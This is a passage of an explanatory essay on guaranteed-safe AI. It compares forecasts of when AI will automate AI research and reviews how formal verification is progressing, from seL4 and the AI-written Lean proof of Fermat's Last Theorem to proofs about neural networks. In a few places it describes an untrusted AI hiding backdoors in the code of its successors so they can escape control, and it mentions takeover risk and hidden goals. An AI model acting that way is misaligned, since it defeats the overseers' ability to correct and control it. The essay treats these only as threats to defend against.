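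Bengio seems more confident that a solution exists, but not that the world will use it in time. He told Wiblin that about eight months of mathematical work had made him much more optimistic about preventing AI from going rogue. He also became more ambitious, extending a plan for a pure predictor to include agents, because companies want agents. But he now thinks a dictatorship built with AI is a more likely catastrophe than an accidental loss of control. On the day of the Canadian and German announcement, BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reported his call for safeguards similar to nuclear arms controls.

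### Which parts have to come first

These plans are easier to compare piece by piece because a single plan can include some work that must be done before general AI arrives and some that general AI could finish.

| Piece of work | Timing its proponents give | Must it come before general AI? | Could general AI help finish it? | Useful afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing weapons, laboratories and AI chips (Tegmark and Omohundro) | "Soon", in 2023 | Yes | With the proofs, but too late for first protection | Yes |
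| Exporting a network's knowledge as verified code (Tegmark) | No date | No | Yes, and it may be necessary | Yes |
| Partial guarantees, such as kill switches (Dalrymple and colleagues) | Quick successes plausible | Preferably | Yes | Yes |
| A guardrail adapted from an existing model (Be Giant) | First products in 2027 | Yes | It improves as the underlying models do | Only if it keeps up |
| A guaranteed agent trained from scratch (80,000 Hours) | More years than months | Yes, if it is to replace untrusted AI | Yes, but Bengio opposes using untrusted AI for this | Yes |

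Bengio's effective deadline comes before general AI. His most urgent request to companies is not to use an untrusted AI to design the next generation, because it could hide backdoors in the code to help its successors escape control. If companies do this anyway, he would need a trustworthy alternative by the time AI automates AI research.

Tegmark, by contrast, would have the most powerful and least trusted networks write the code, and would rely on proofs to catch anything harmful. These positions are compatible for a messaging app, because people can specify what it must do and a checker can reject code that does anything else. They are incompatible for a program that trains the next AI, because a proof could show that the program carries out the training exactly as written, but nobody yet knows how to specify that the resulting network must have no hidden goals.

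## When do forecasters expect transformative general AI?

As of late 2026, the most closely argued short-timeline forecasts put the automation of AI research in 2027 or 2028, while longer-timeline forecasts put transformative AI in the late 2030s or beyond. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because few forecasters try to date transformative general AI itself. Most choose a narrower milestone that they can describe precisely.

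The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, uses three milestones. An automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A superhuman AI researcher exists once the company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, so it could automate all white-collar work. The last milestone is closest to transformative general AI, although it doesn't require the AI to be widely used.

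### The move to 2027

In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027. They put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had seen only an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

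The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days before. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

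That figure is less certain than the interval suggests. Other methods of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check that guess properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's help alone now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which is roughly 80 per cent of a 90 per cent increase. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent. The same calculation using the 1.4 figure for all developers would have given about 1.3, which is much less surprising.

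They then estimated a date in several ways:

- Extending the recent trend in "research taste", or skill at deciding which experiments are worth running, gives a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's own chart of how far it has automated its research tasks gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7 figure gives a median of February 2027.

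The agreement between these methods is less reassuring than it looks, since most of them lean on data from a single company.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) went further than the assessment, writing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra is a forecaster at METR but did not work on the assessment. Whether the acceleration will compound is uncertain. Better AI can design and run more experiments, but the experiments still need chips, and the easy improvements may run out.

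The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the updates went in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

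### What Irving and the laboratory leaders expect

Short forecasts predate the METR report. On 29 June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he expected full superintelligence in roughly two to three years, between mid-2028 and mid-2029. He said it could also take 10 to 20 years, and he hopes it will.

Irving's largest uncertainty is whether AI will remain much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check than at "fuzzy" tasks that need judgement, intuition and long-term planning. If it does, AI could become superhuman at programming and mathematics while managers, diplomats and doctors still do most of their own thinking. Irving believes people overestimate this bottleneck.

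Laboratory leaders have been giving early dates for longer. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted general AI within five years, by about 2030. Anthropic made the boldest forecast, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Dario Amodei describes powerful AI as, among other things, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but argues that the prediction is imprecise, lacks intermediate predictions and is unlikely to come true.

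Anthropic stated in the papers for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when overall progress is twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The threshold concerns the speed of progress, so a company could cross it well before it had AI that could do every researcher's job.

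### Longer forecasts

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, told Wiblin on 2 July 2026 that his median year for transformative AI was 2038. He defines it as AI that is capable of taking over the world and that makes science and technology advance at least twice as fast as before. He chose this definition to mark the deadline for alignment work.

He finds an intelligence explosion credible, but thinks self-improving AI will probably not cause one. Much depends on whether AI advances mostly through small adjustments, each kept when it helps, or through rare creative ideas, such as the original idea of building intelligence from networks of simple units. Current models may be able to make the adjustments, but they have not yet shown that they can come up with such ideas.

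Ord also argues that a superintelligence trained in a data centre would resemble a brilliant new graduate. It could be the best applicant for an entry-level job in any field and still be unready to run Apple, because some knowledge comes only from working inside a company, earning trust and living through events that haven't happened yet. Many copies could learn faster by pooling their experience. He guesses that reaching senior-level performance would take six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

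Ord's 2038 forecast and the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast are partly for different events. But a top-expert-dominating AI would probably meet Ord's definition soon after it existed, and Lifland and colleagues give it roughly an even chance of arriving before 2028. The forecasts therefore still differ by about a decade, mostly because the forecasters disagree about whether automating AI research quickly leads to AI that can do everything else. Ord can't rule out transformative AI arriving within nine months, so he doesn't treat 2038 as a safe planning date. He wants governments to prepare for an early arrival while also building institutions that might take ten years to mature.

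Other researchers expect slow change even if AI becomes very capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the economic effects will take decades because organisations change slowly. Irving's view partly supports theirs. He thinks that if companies stopped training new models, people could spend ten years learning to use the existing ones better. But he concludes from this that people would lose less from a pause than they fear.

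Forecasts of transformative general AI can vary widely with the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in late 2023. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for an even chance was 2116, although the two events sound almost identical. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro cited Metaculus dates of 2027 for a system that could pass a set of language, mathematics and video-game tests, and 2032 for one that could pass a harder set, which included assembling a model car. None of these forecasts reflects developments since 2023.

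| Forecaster | Date made | Event | Central estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | 2027 | Methods give February 2027 to mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Around the start of 2028 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably by the end of 2028 | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
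| Geoffrey Irving | June 2026 | Full superintelligence | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 | Could take 10–20 years |
| Toby Ord | July 2026 | AI able to take over the world, with science moving twice as fast | 2038 | From within nine months to after 2040 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | "Powerful AI" | By early 2027 | None given |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Late 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |

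### How a doubling time becomes a date

For most of 2025 and early 2026, the main evidence for forecasts that transformative general AI would arrive soon was METR's time horizon, which ARIA cited when explaining why it had cancelled its machine-learning competition. METR collects tasks, most of them in software, and records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. AI models attempt the tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent success rate. METR publishes the results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it has updated from time to time.

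The longest time horizon reached about 6 hours in 2025 with GPT-5.2 and about 12 hours in early 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 130.8 days since 2023.

Turning this into a date requires a target length and the assumption that the doubling time stays constant. If $H_0$ is today's horizon, $H$ the target and $D$ the doubling time, the wait is

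$$D \times \log_2\left(\frac{H}{H_0}\right)$$

Suppose that AI can automate AI research once its time horizon reaches a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Starting from 12 hours at the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, that takes 7.4 doublings. If each doubling takes 130.8 days, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours after about 965 days, in September 2028. If each takes 196.5 days, it gets there in January 2030. The two doubling times come from different periods of past data, so the choice of period alone moves the date by 16 months.

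Forecasts depend as much on the time horizon an automated coder would need, and nobody knows what that is. Kokotajlo had assumed three years, measured at 80 per cent reliability. In April 2026 he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At the four-month doubling time he was using, that judgement alone brings the automated coder's expected arrival forward by about six months. By August the AI Futures Project doubted whether any finite horizon would correspond to full automation.

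The starting point is also uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, a gap of nearly two doublings, or about eight months of progress. This horizon is the length of task the model completes half the time, and a model that fails that often is a poor substitute for an employee. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which is always much shorter.

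Measurements of AI capabilities get worse as models improve. METR has few very long tasks, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that the human completion times for those are more often guesses than the times for shorter tasks. In January METR acknowledged that its task set had relatively few tasks the newest models could not do. When Metavert read METR's data in October, the last logged update was from 8 May. The best-known measure of AI progress therefore provided little information about the second half of 2026, when progress seems to have sped up.

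The doubling time may not stay constant either. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, uses the January update to estimate tenfold growth a year, up from about 3.3-fold under METR's older estimate, but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Part of the recent growth came from spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, and a company can't keep multiplying that spending once it is a large share of the total. Others expect each doubling to come faster than the last, because a worker who can plan for a month may already have most of the skills needed to plan for a year.

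The length of tasks AI can complete also varies by field. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete had doubled roughly every eight months, from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The institute warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

Because of these problems, the AI Futures Project now gives more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It assumes the extra speed, meaning uplift minus one, grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI becomes an automated coder. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take 21 months and put the automated coder in spring 2028.

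This method has a clearer target but a much vaguer starting point. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speed-up in April, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. A METR study of programmers found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.04 would move the date to spring 2030.

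### Two measurements that don't use METR's tasks

Epoch AI, a research group, tests longer jobs with MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. One of these programs was the bioinformatics toolkit that Opus 4.6 rebuilt. That job would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week, which is about 7 to 57 times the time horizon that METR measured for the same model.

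Both numbers can be right, because a model rebuilding a program can repeatedly compare its version with the original until they match. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expects the gap to widen. For difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, it predicts a 50 per cent horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, but one closer to hours or days at 90 per cent reliability. MirrorCode is therefore strong evidence that AI can do very long jobs of one kind, but it doesn't show much about the fuzzy tasks on which Irving's forecast depends.

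The other measurement is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. On 22 November OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on its own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the computing power and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

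This evidence comes from a different company and does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks, so the acceleration at Anthropic is harder to dismiss as a quirk of one company's benchmarks. It came out too late to influence the AI Futures Project's November forecast. But nobody knows how low the loss must fall before a model can replace a researcher, so forecasters can't predict a date from this evidence alone.

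### How good have past forecasts been?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (24 October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Someone who had assumed that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take 6 to 18 months would have done well.

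Some of the errors were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year. Models reached 94 per cent by September. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a similar mistake, a forecast that METR's horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 had already reached half that in February.

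The most aggressive forecasters, by contrast, expected progress to be faster than it was. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the quantities they had predicted were advancing at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario. They later raised this figure to about 75 per cent. Those averages include measures such as benchmark scores and revenue. The quantity that matters most for whether AI will automate AI research is how much AI speeds up software research, and the group's August review found that this speedup was much smaller than in the scenario.

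Todd's findings are a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses forecasts that general AI will arrive soon as company hype. They also weaken the case for deferring to superforecasters about AI. They are much weaker evidence that general AI will arrive earlier than people now expect, because Todd scored predictions about revenue and test results over a year and a half. On FrontierMath, models went from far below Todd's forecast to nearly solving the test, yet people still do most intellectual work. Progress was faster than he expected, but a high score turned out to mean less than many people would have guessed in 2025.

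Forecasters have also had time to correct themselves, so correcting their forecasts again could count the same evidence twice. Kokotajlo has moved his dates both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. That September, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that his median for general AI was 2029, partly because a METR study had found that AI assistants slowed experienced programmers down. In July 2026 he told Rodriguez and Cox that he expected AI to fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and by November he had moved his forecast to 2027.

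His colleague Brendan Halstead changed his forecast even faster. In August 2026 Halstead put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60 per cent, because he thought the model's 70 per cent was too confident. Three months later he and the rest of the group thought that a superhuman researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. METR's report was important evidence, but it was partly redacted, and a forecast that can move this far because of one report could move back just as quickly.

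## Is formal verification on track?

If AI automates AI research in 2027 or 2028, as in the shorter forecasts, formal verification has at most a couple of years left to mature. How close it is to maturity depends on what people want to prove. In 2026 AI began to write machine-checked proofs of major theorems within weeks, and then to prove useful facts about ordinary software on a large scale. But nobody can yet prove much about how a large neural network behaves.

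### What a proof cost before AI

seL4 was for years the best-known verified software. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can do. It had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The group verified 7,500 lines of the C, but not the assembly code or the code that starts the machine. The researchers wrote 200,000 lines of proof by hand for a computer to check, or about 27 for every line of C they verified.

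The project took about 25 person-years. About 12 of those went into verifying the kernel itself, and most of the rest into tools and proof libraries. Verifying the kernel alone took 1.6 person-years per thousand lines of C, or $320 a line if an engineer costs $200,000 a year.

The effort also grew faster than the system. A proof about a kernel relies on invariants, and every operation has to preserve every invariant. Suppose a kernel has 100 operations and 20 invariants, giving 2,000 combinations to prove. A kernel twice the size might have 200 operations and 40 invariants, giving 8,000 combinations. If doubling the size always quadrupled the work, a program a hundred times as big as seL4 would take 120,000 person-years, instead of the 1,200 it would take if work grew in proportion to size.

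A microkernel is especially hard to verify because its designers keep it small by letting its parts depend heavily on one another. Verification should scale better for programs with loosely connected parts. But few programmers designed today's software with proofs in mind, and even a small change to a verified program could require rewriting much of its proof. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes work on two remedies: predicting the effort before starting and generating a program together with its proof. Most software remained unverified because the manual work cost too much.

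The work on the seL4 microkernel produced a very strong result. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes proofs that extend from the C code down to the binary code that the processor runs, and up to security properties such as which programs may access which data. But the guarantees vary with the chip. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the proof of correct compilation for two processor families, ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V, and proved limits on running time for one ARM11 processor.

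### Eleven days for Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a community effort to translate the proof into Lean. He had a five-year grant for the work, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

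In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents finished a Lean proof in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, more than five times the length of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. The agents produced about six billion tokens (word fragments) of output, roughly 460 per line. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, that output would cost $150,000, plus the cost of everything the agents read.

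The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of how theorems depend on each other, so that agents working in parallel can pick their next task from it. Agents also checked whether statements were true before others tried to prove them, which caught several false ones early.

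People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a log of the run, also shows that the agents badly underestimated their own speed. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a key theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

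The agents had a detailed published argument to follow, so their success is mainly evidence that they can translate known mathematics. The same is true of a larger project by the start-up Axiom Math to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, as well as many smaller errors, so machine checking also improved the mathematics.

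AI can write checkable proofs of new results too. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, and about 45 per cent of them came with some Lean code. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, points out that some of it proves only intermediate results. Of 290 theorems with accompanying code, about 38 are not even stated in it. One manuscript contains a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. The share of manuscripts with a checkable main result is therefore probably nearer 40 per cent.

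### Can anyone check 43 million lines?

A proof checker is a small program, but checking a huge proof still takes a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked the Xena blogger to examine the Fermat proof, the blogger's own machine ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough. Needing that much hardware is acceptable for a famous theorem, but it would be a nuisance for a company that updates its software every day, unless it could recheck only the parts that had changed.

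Checkers also have faults. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits used a bug in Lean's checker to make it accept a bogus proof only a few lines long (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. It is a poor reason to doubt the real Fermat proof, which two external checkers also accepted.

People have more trouble than computers with proofs of this size. The Fermat proof is mostly machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven Lean experts support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible. They think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage. Their concern also applies to guaranteed-safe AI, because proofs about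 power grids or medical devices would need shared libraries too, and a poor definition in a library could affect every project that used it.

### How far this carries over to software

Proving a program correct differs from proving a mathematical theorem. Most of the individual steps are easier, but there are a great many of them, and usually no human has written out the argument first. Somebody also has to model the processor that the program runs on. And programmers keep changing the program, so the proof has to be updated.

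Researchers measure part of this ability with "vericoding", in which an AI model must write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program meets it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tests off-the-shelf models in three languages on 12,504 specifications, about half of them new.

| Language | Specifications | Success rate, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
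| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, a tool for programs in Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

A model has to do more of the proving itself in Lean than in Dafny or Verus, which pass many of the steps to an automatic solver. On pure verification in Dafny, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year, so the benchmark's low scores were probably going to be out of date soon.

Other benchmarks cover different parts of the job. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes VERINA, in which models write specifications as well as code and proofs in Lean, and CLEVER, a curated set of verified programming problems. Dalek-Bench is closer to an engineer's work because models have to complete or repair proofs inside a large existing project. Models still performed poorly on it in May 2026. High scores on short, separate tasks are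 therefore limited evidence that AI can maintain a verified system.

The same problem appeared in earlier work on seL4. GPT-4 proved only 20 per cent of a set of theorems from the project, although nearly 40 per cent of them could be proved in one line. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, by He, Li and colleagues, addresses this by combining a language model with a systematic search for proofs in systems software. By the time it appeared, general-purpose models were taking on much larger tasks with far less specialised help.

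#### Proofs for 123 libraries

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published by Anthropic on 22 October 2026, reports the largest demonstration so far. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem worked on open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes software, feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test contains a small program that passes an input to the library. The team turned these tests into specifications and had Claude prove that no input could cause a failure.

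The proofs cover 239 such entry points in 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. There are more than $2^{500,000,000}$ possible inputs of that size, so fuzzing could have tried only a tiny fraction of them.

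Claude's proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). They are written in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 processor instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Since a line of C usually becomes several instructions, Claude's proofs are much longer than seL4's for the same amount of code. They also establish less, because a library that always exits normally with the wrong answer would still satisfy these specifications.

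The work was useful even where the proofs failed. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes. One was a buffer overflow, a common type of security flaw, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows the published standard for the format, which is much closer to the seL4 team's kind of result. But compression is unusually well suited to this kind of proof because its standard is already precise.

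One weakness is that the proofs concern code for RISC-V processors in a simplified model of Linux. Most servers use x86 processors, and a proof about one compiled version of a program does not automatically apply to another. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the security company Zellic and its partner V12 believe is the first machine-checked proof about everything a Linux process does while running a complete x86 program of a common kind. Like the RISC-V proofs, it covers the final machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Experts guided the AI models, and the companies are still developing a reusable method.

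Theorem's *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification. The same speed-up would cut the 12 person-years of work on the seL4 operating-system kernel to about eight working days. But the figure comes from translating material from Rocq to Lean, where people could write one general recipe that supplied the specification for every task. A kernel has no such recipe, so eight days is optimistic.

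Even with these limits, progress on software has been fast. In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann wrote that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream, because it would make proofs cheap and people would need a way to trust AI-written code. Eleven months later, Keles (2026) concluded in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that this had happened, but warned that systems people call verified can still have bugs. "Mainstream" is a slight overstatement, since most software still has no proofs. For the software half of guaranteed-safe AI, the main bottleneck is shifting from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) also argue this in *The proof is in the spec*.

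### Did the refutation of a famous hypothesis make solvers faster?

The automatic solvers behind tools such as Dafny spend much of their time on logic problems. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every choice takes up to $2^n$ steps. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant $c > 0$.

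OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that takes $2^{o(n)}$ steps, so the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of $n$ as $n$ grows. One might hope that verification would take less computation too.

It has not, because the advantage appears only on impractically large inputs. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that even the better of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly $2^{266}$ atoms. Szeider's calculation doesn't cover Anthropic's algorithm, but a bound of the form $2^{o(n)}$ does not guarantee a speedup on inputs of practical size.

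Existing solvers already do much better than exhaustive search on many real problems because they can exploit the structure of those problems. The refutation therefore does not change today's tools. But it removes one reason to think a much better general algorithm is impossible, and someone may eventually find a practical one.

### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is also a program, and it is feasible to prove that it carries out its arithmetic correctly. Proving something useful about its answers is hard, because nobody wrote the billions of numbers inside a large network to follow any rule.

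Researchers have mostly proved local robustness. They take one input, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and prove that the network gives the same label to every picture that differs from it only slightly. If $x$ is the photograph, $f$ gives the network's label and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel, the property is

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

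The proof covers a vast number of pictures, but they all look almost exactly like the original. A different photograph of the same sign needs a new proof.

A small example shows why even this becomes difficult. Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0.4 and 0.6. It has two neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

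The output $y$ is the distance between the two inputs, so it can never exceed 0.2. A fast verifier calculates a range for each neuron separately. It calculates a maximum of 0.2 for both $h_1$ and $h_2$, and adds these to get an upper bound of 0.4 for $y$. If the specification requires $y$ to stay below 0.3, the network is safe but the verifier can't prove it, because the method ignores that the two neurons are never active together.

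An exact verifier can consider each combination of active and inactive neurons. Two neurons have four combinations, but 50 have about a quadrillion. Practical tools use the fast method first and split into cases only where the range is too loose. This works well for small networks, and for larger ones whose training keeps the ranges tight. In a deep network, the errors usually build up from layer to layer until the range is so wide that it is almost useless.

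By 2022, the best methods could handle a million neurons, still far short of what a language model would require. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 96 layers with 49,152 neurons of this general type in each, or 4.7 million in total. It recalculates their values for every token in a text of up to 2,048 tokens. A proof about all texts of that length would have to cover nearly 10 billion neuron values, as well as the attention mechanism, which multiplies changing quantities together and is harder to bound. Frontier models in 2026 are larger and read much longer texts.

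Besides size, another obstacle is that some safety properties are hard to express as formulas. A simple formula can define every picture close to a given one, but not every request that would help someone build a weapon. Even with a proof that a language model gives the same answer after a tiny change to its internal numbers, we would know little about whether it deceives its users.

AI's success with theorems helps less here than one might expect, because an AI can't prove a false statement, and a network trained without verification in mind may not have the property people want. Even when it does, the shortest proof could be too long to use. Better tools would still help. According to Lean's timeline of the year, developers released TorchLean in May 2026, connecting Lean with PyTorch, the software many researchers use to build networks. Such a connection makes proofs about networks easier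 to write down, but it doesn't remove the explosion of cases.

Guaranteed-safe AI can avoid much of this problem because the gatekeeper workflow requires a certificate only for the deployed system, which could be ordinary code or a small network. But people would then be limited to what such a system can do. If the most valuable uses of AI turn out to need a large network acting directly in the world, current verification methods are almost useless for them.

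### Milestones to watch in 2027 and 2028

These milestones would show whether the progress of 2026 is producing tools people can depend on. The thresholds are judgement calls, but anyone could check whether they have been met by the date given.

| What to measure | Starting point | On track if | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a full correctness proof | About $320 a line for seL4 | Under $10 a line, including staff time, for a program of at least 10,000 lines | End of 2027 |
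| Proofs that survive changes | Proofs for 123 libraries | At least 100 of the libraries have valid proofs for their current release | October 2027 |
| Reliability of checkers | One proof could fool both Lean and nanoda in 2026 | Nobody fools two independent checkers with one proof for a full year | End of 2027 |
| Resistance to attack | ARIA's attackers began work in autumn 2026 | A verified component in public use goes six months without a breach of a proved property | End of 2027 |
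| Neural networks | About a million neurons, near chosen inputs | A useful property holds for every permitted input of a network with 100 million neurons | End of 2028 |

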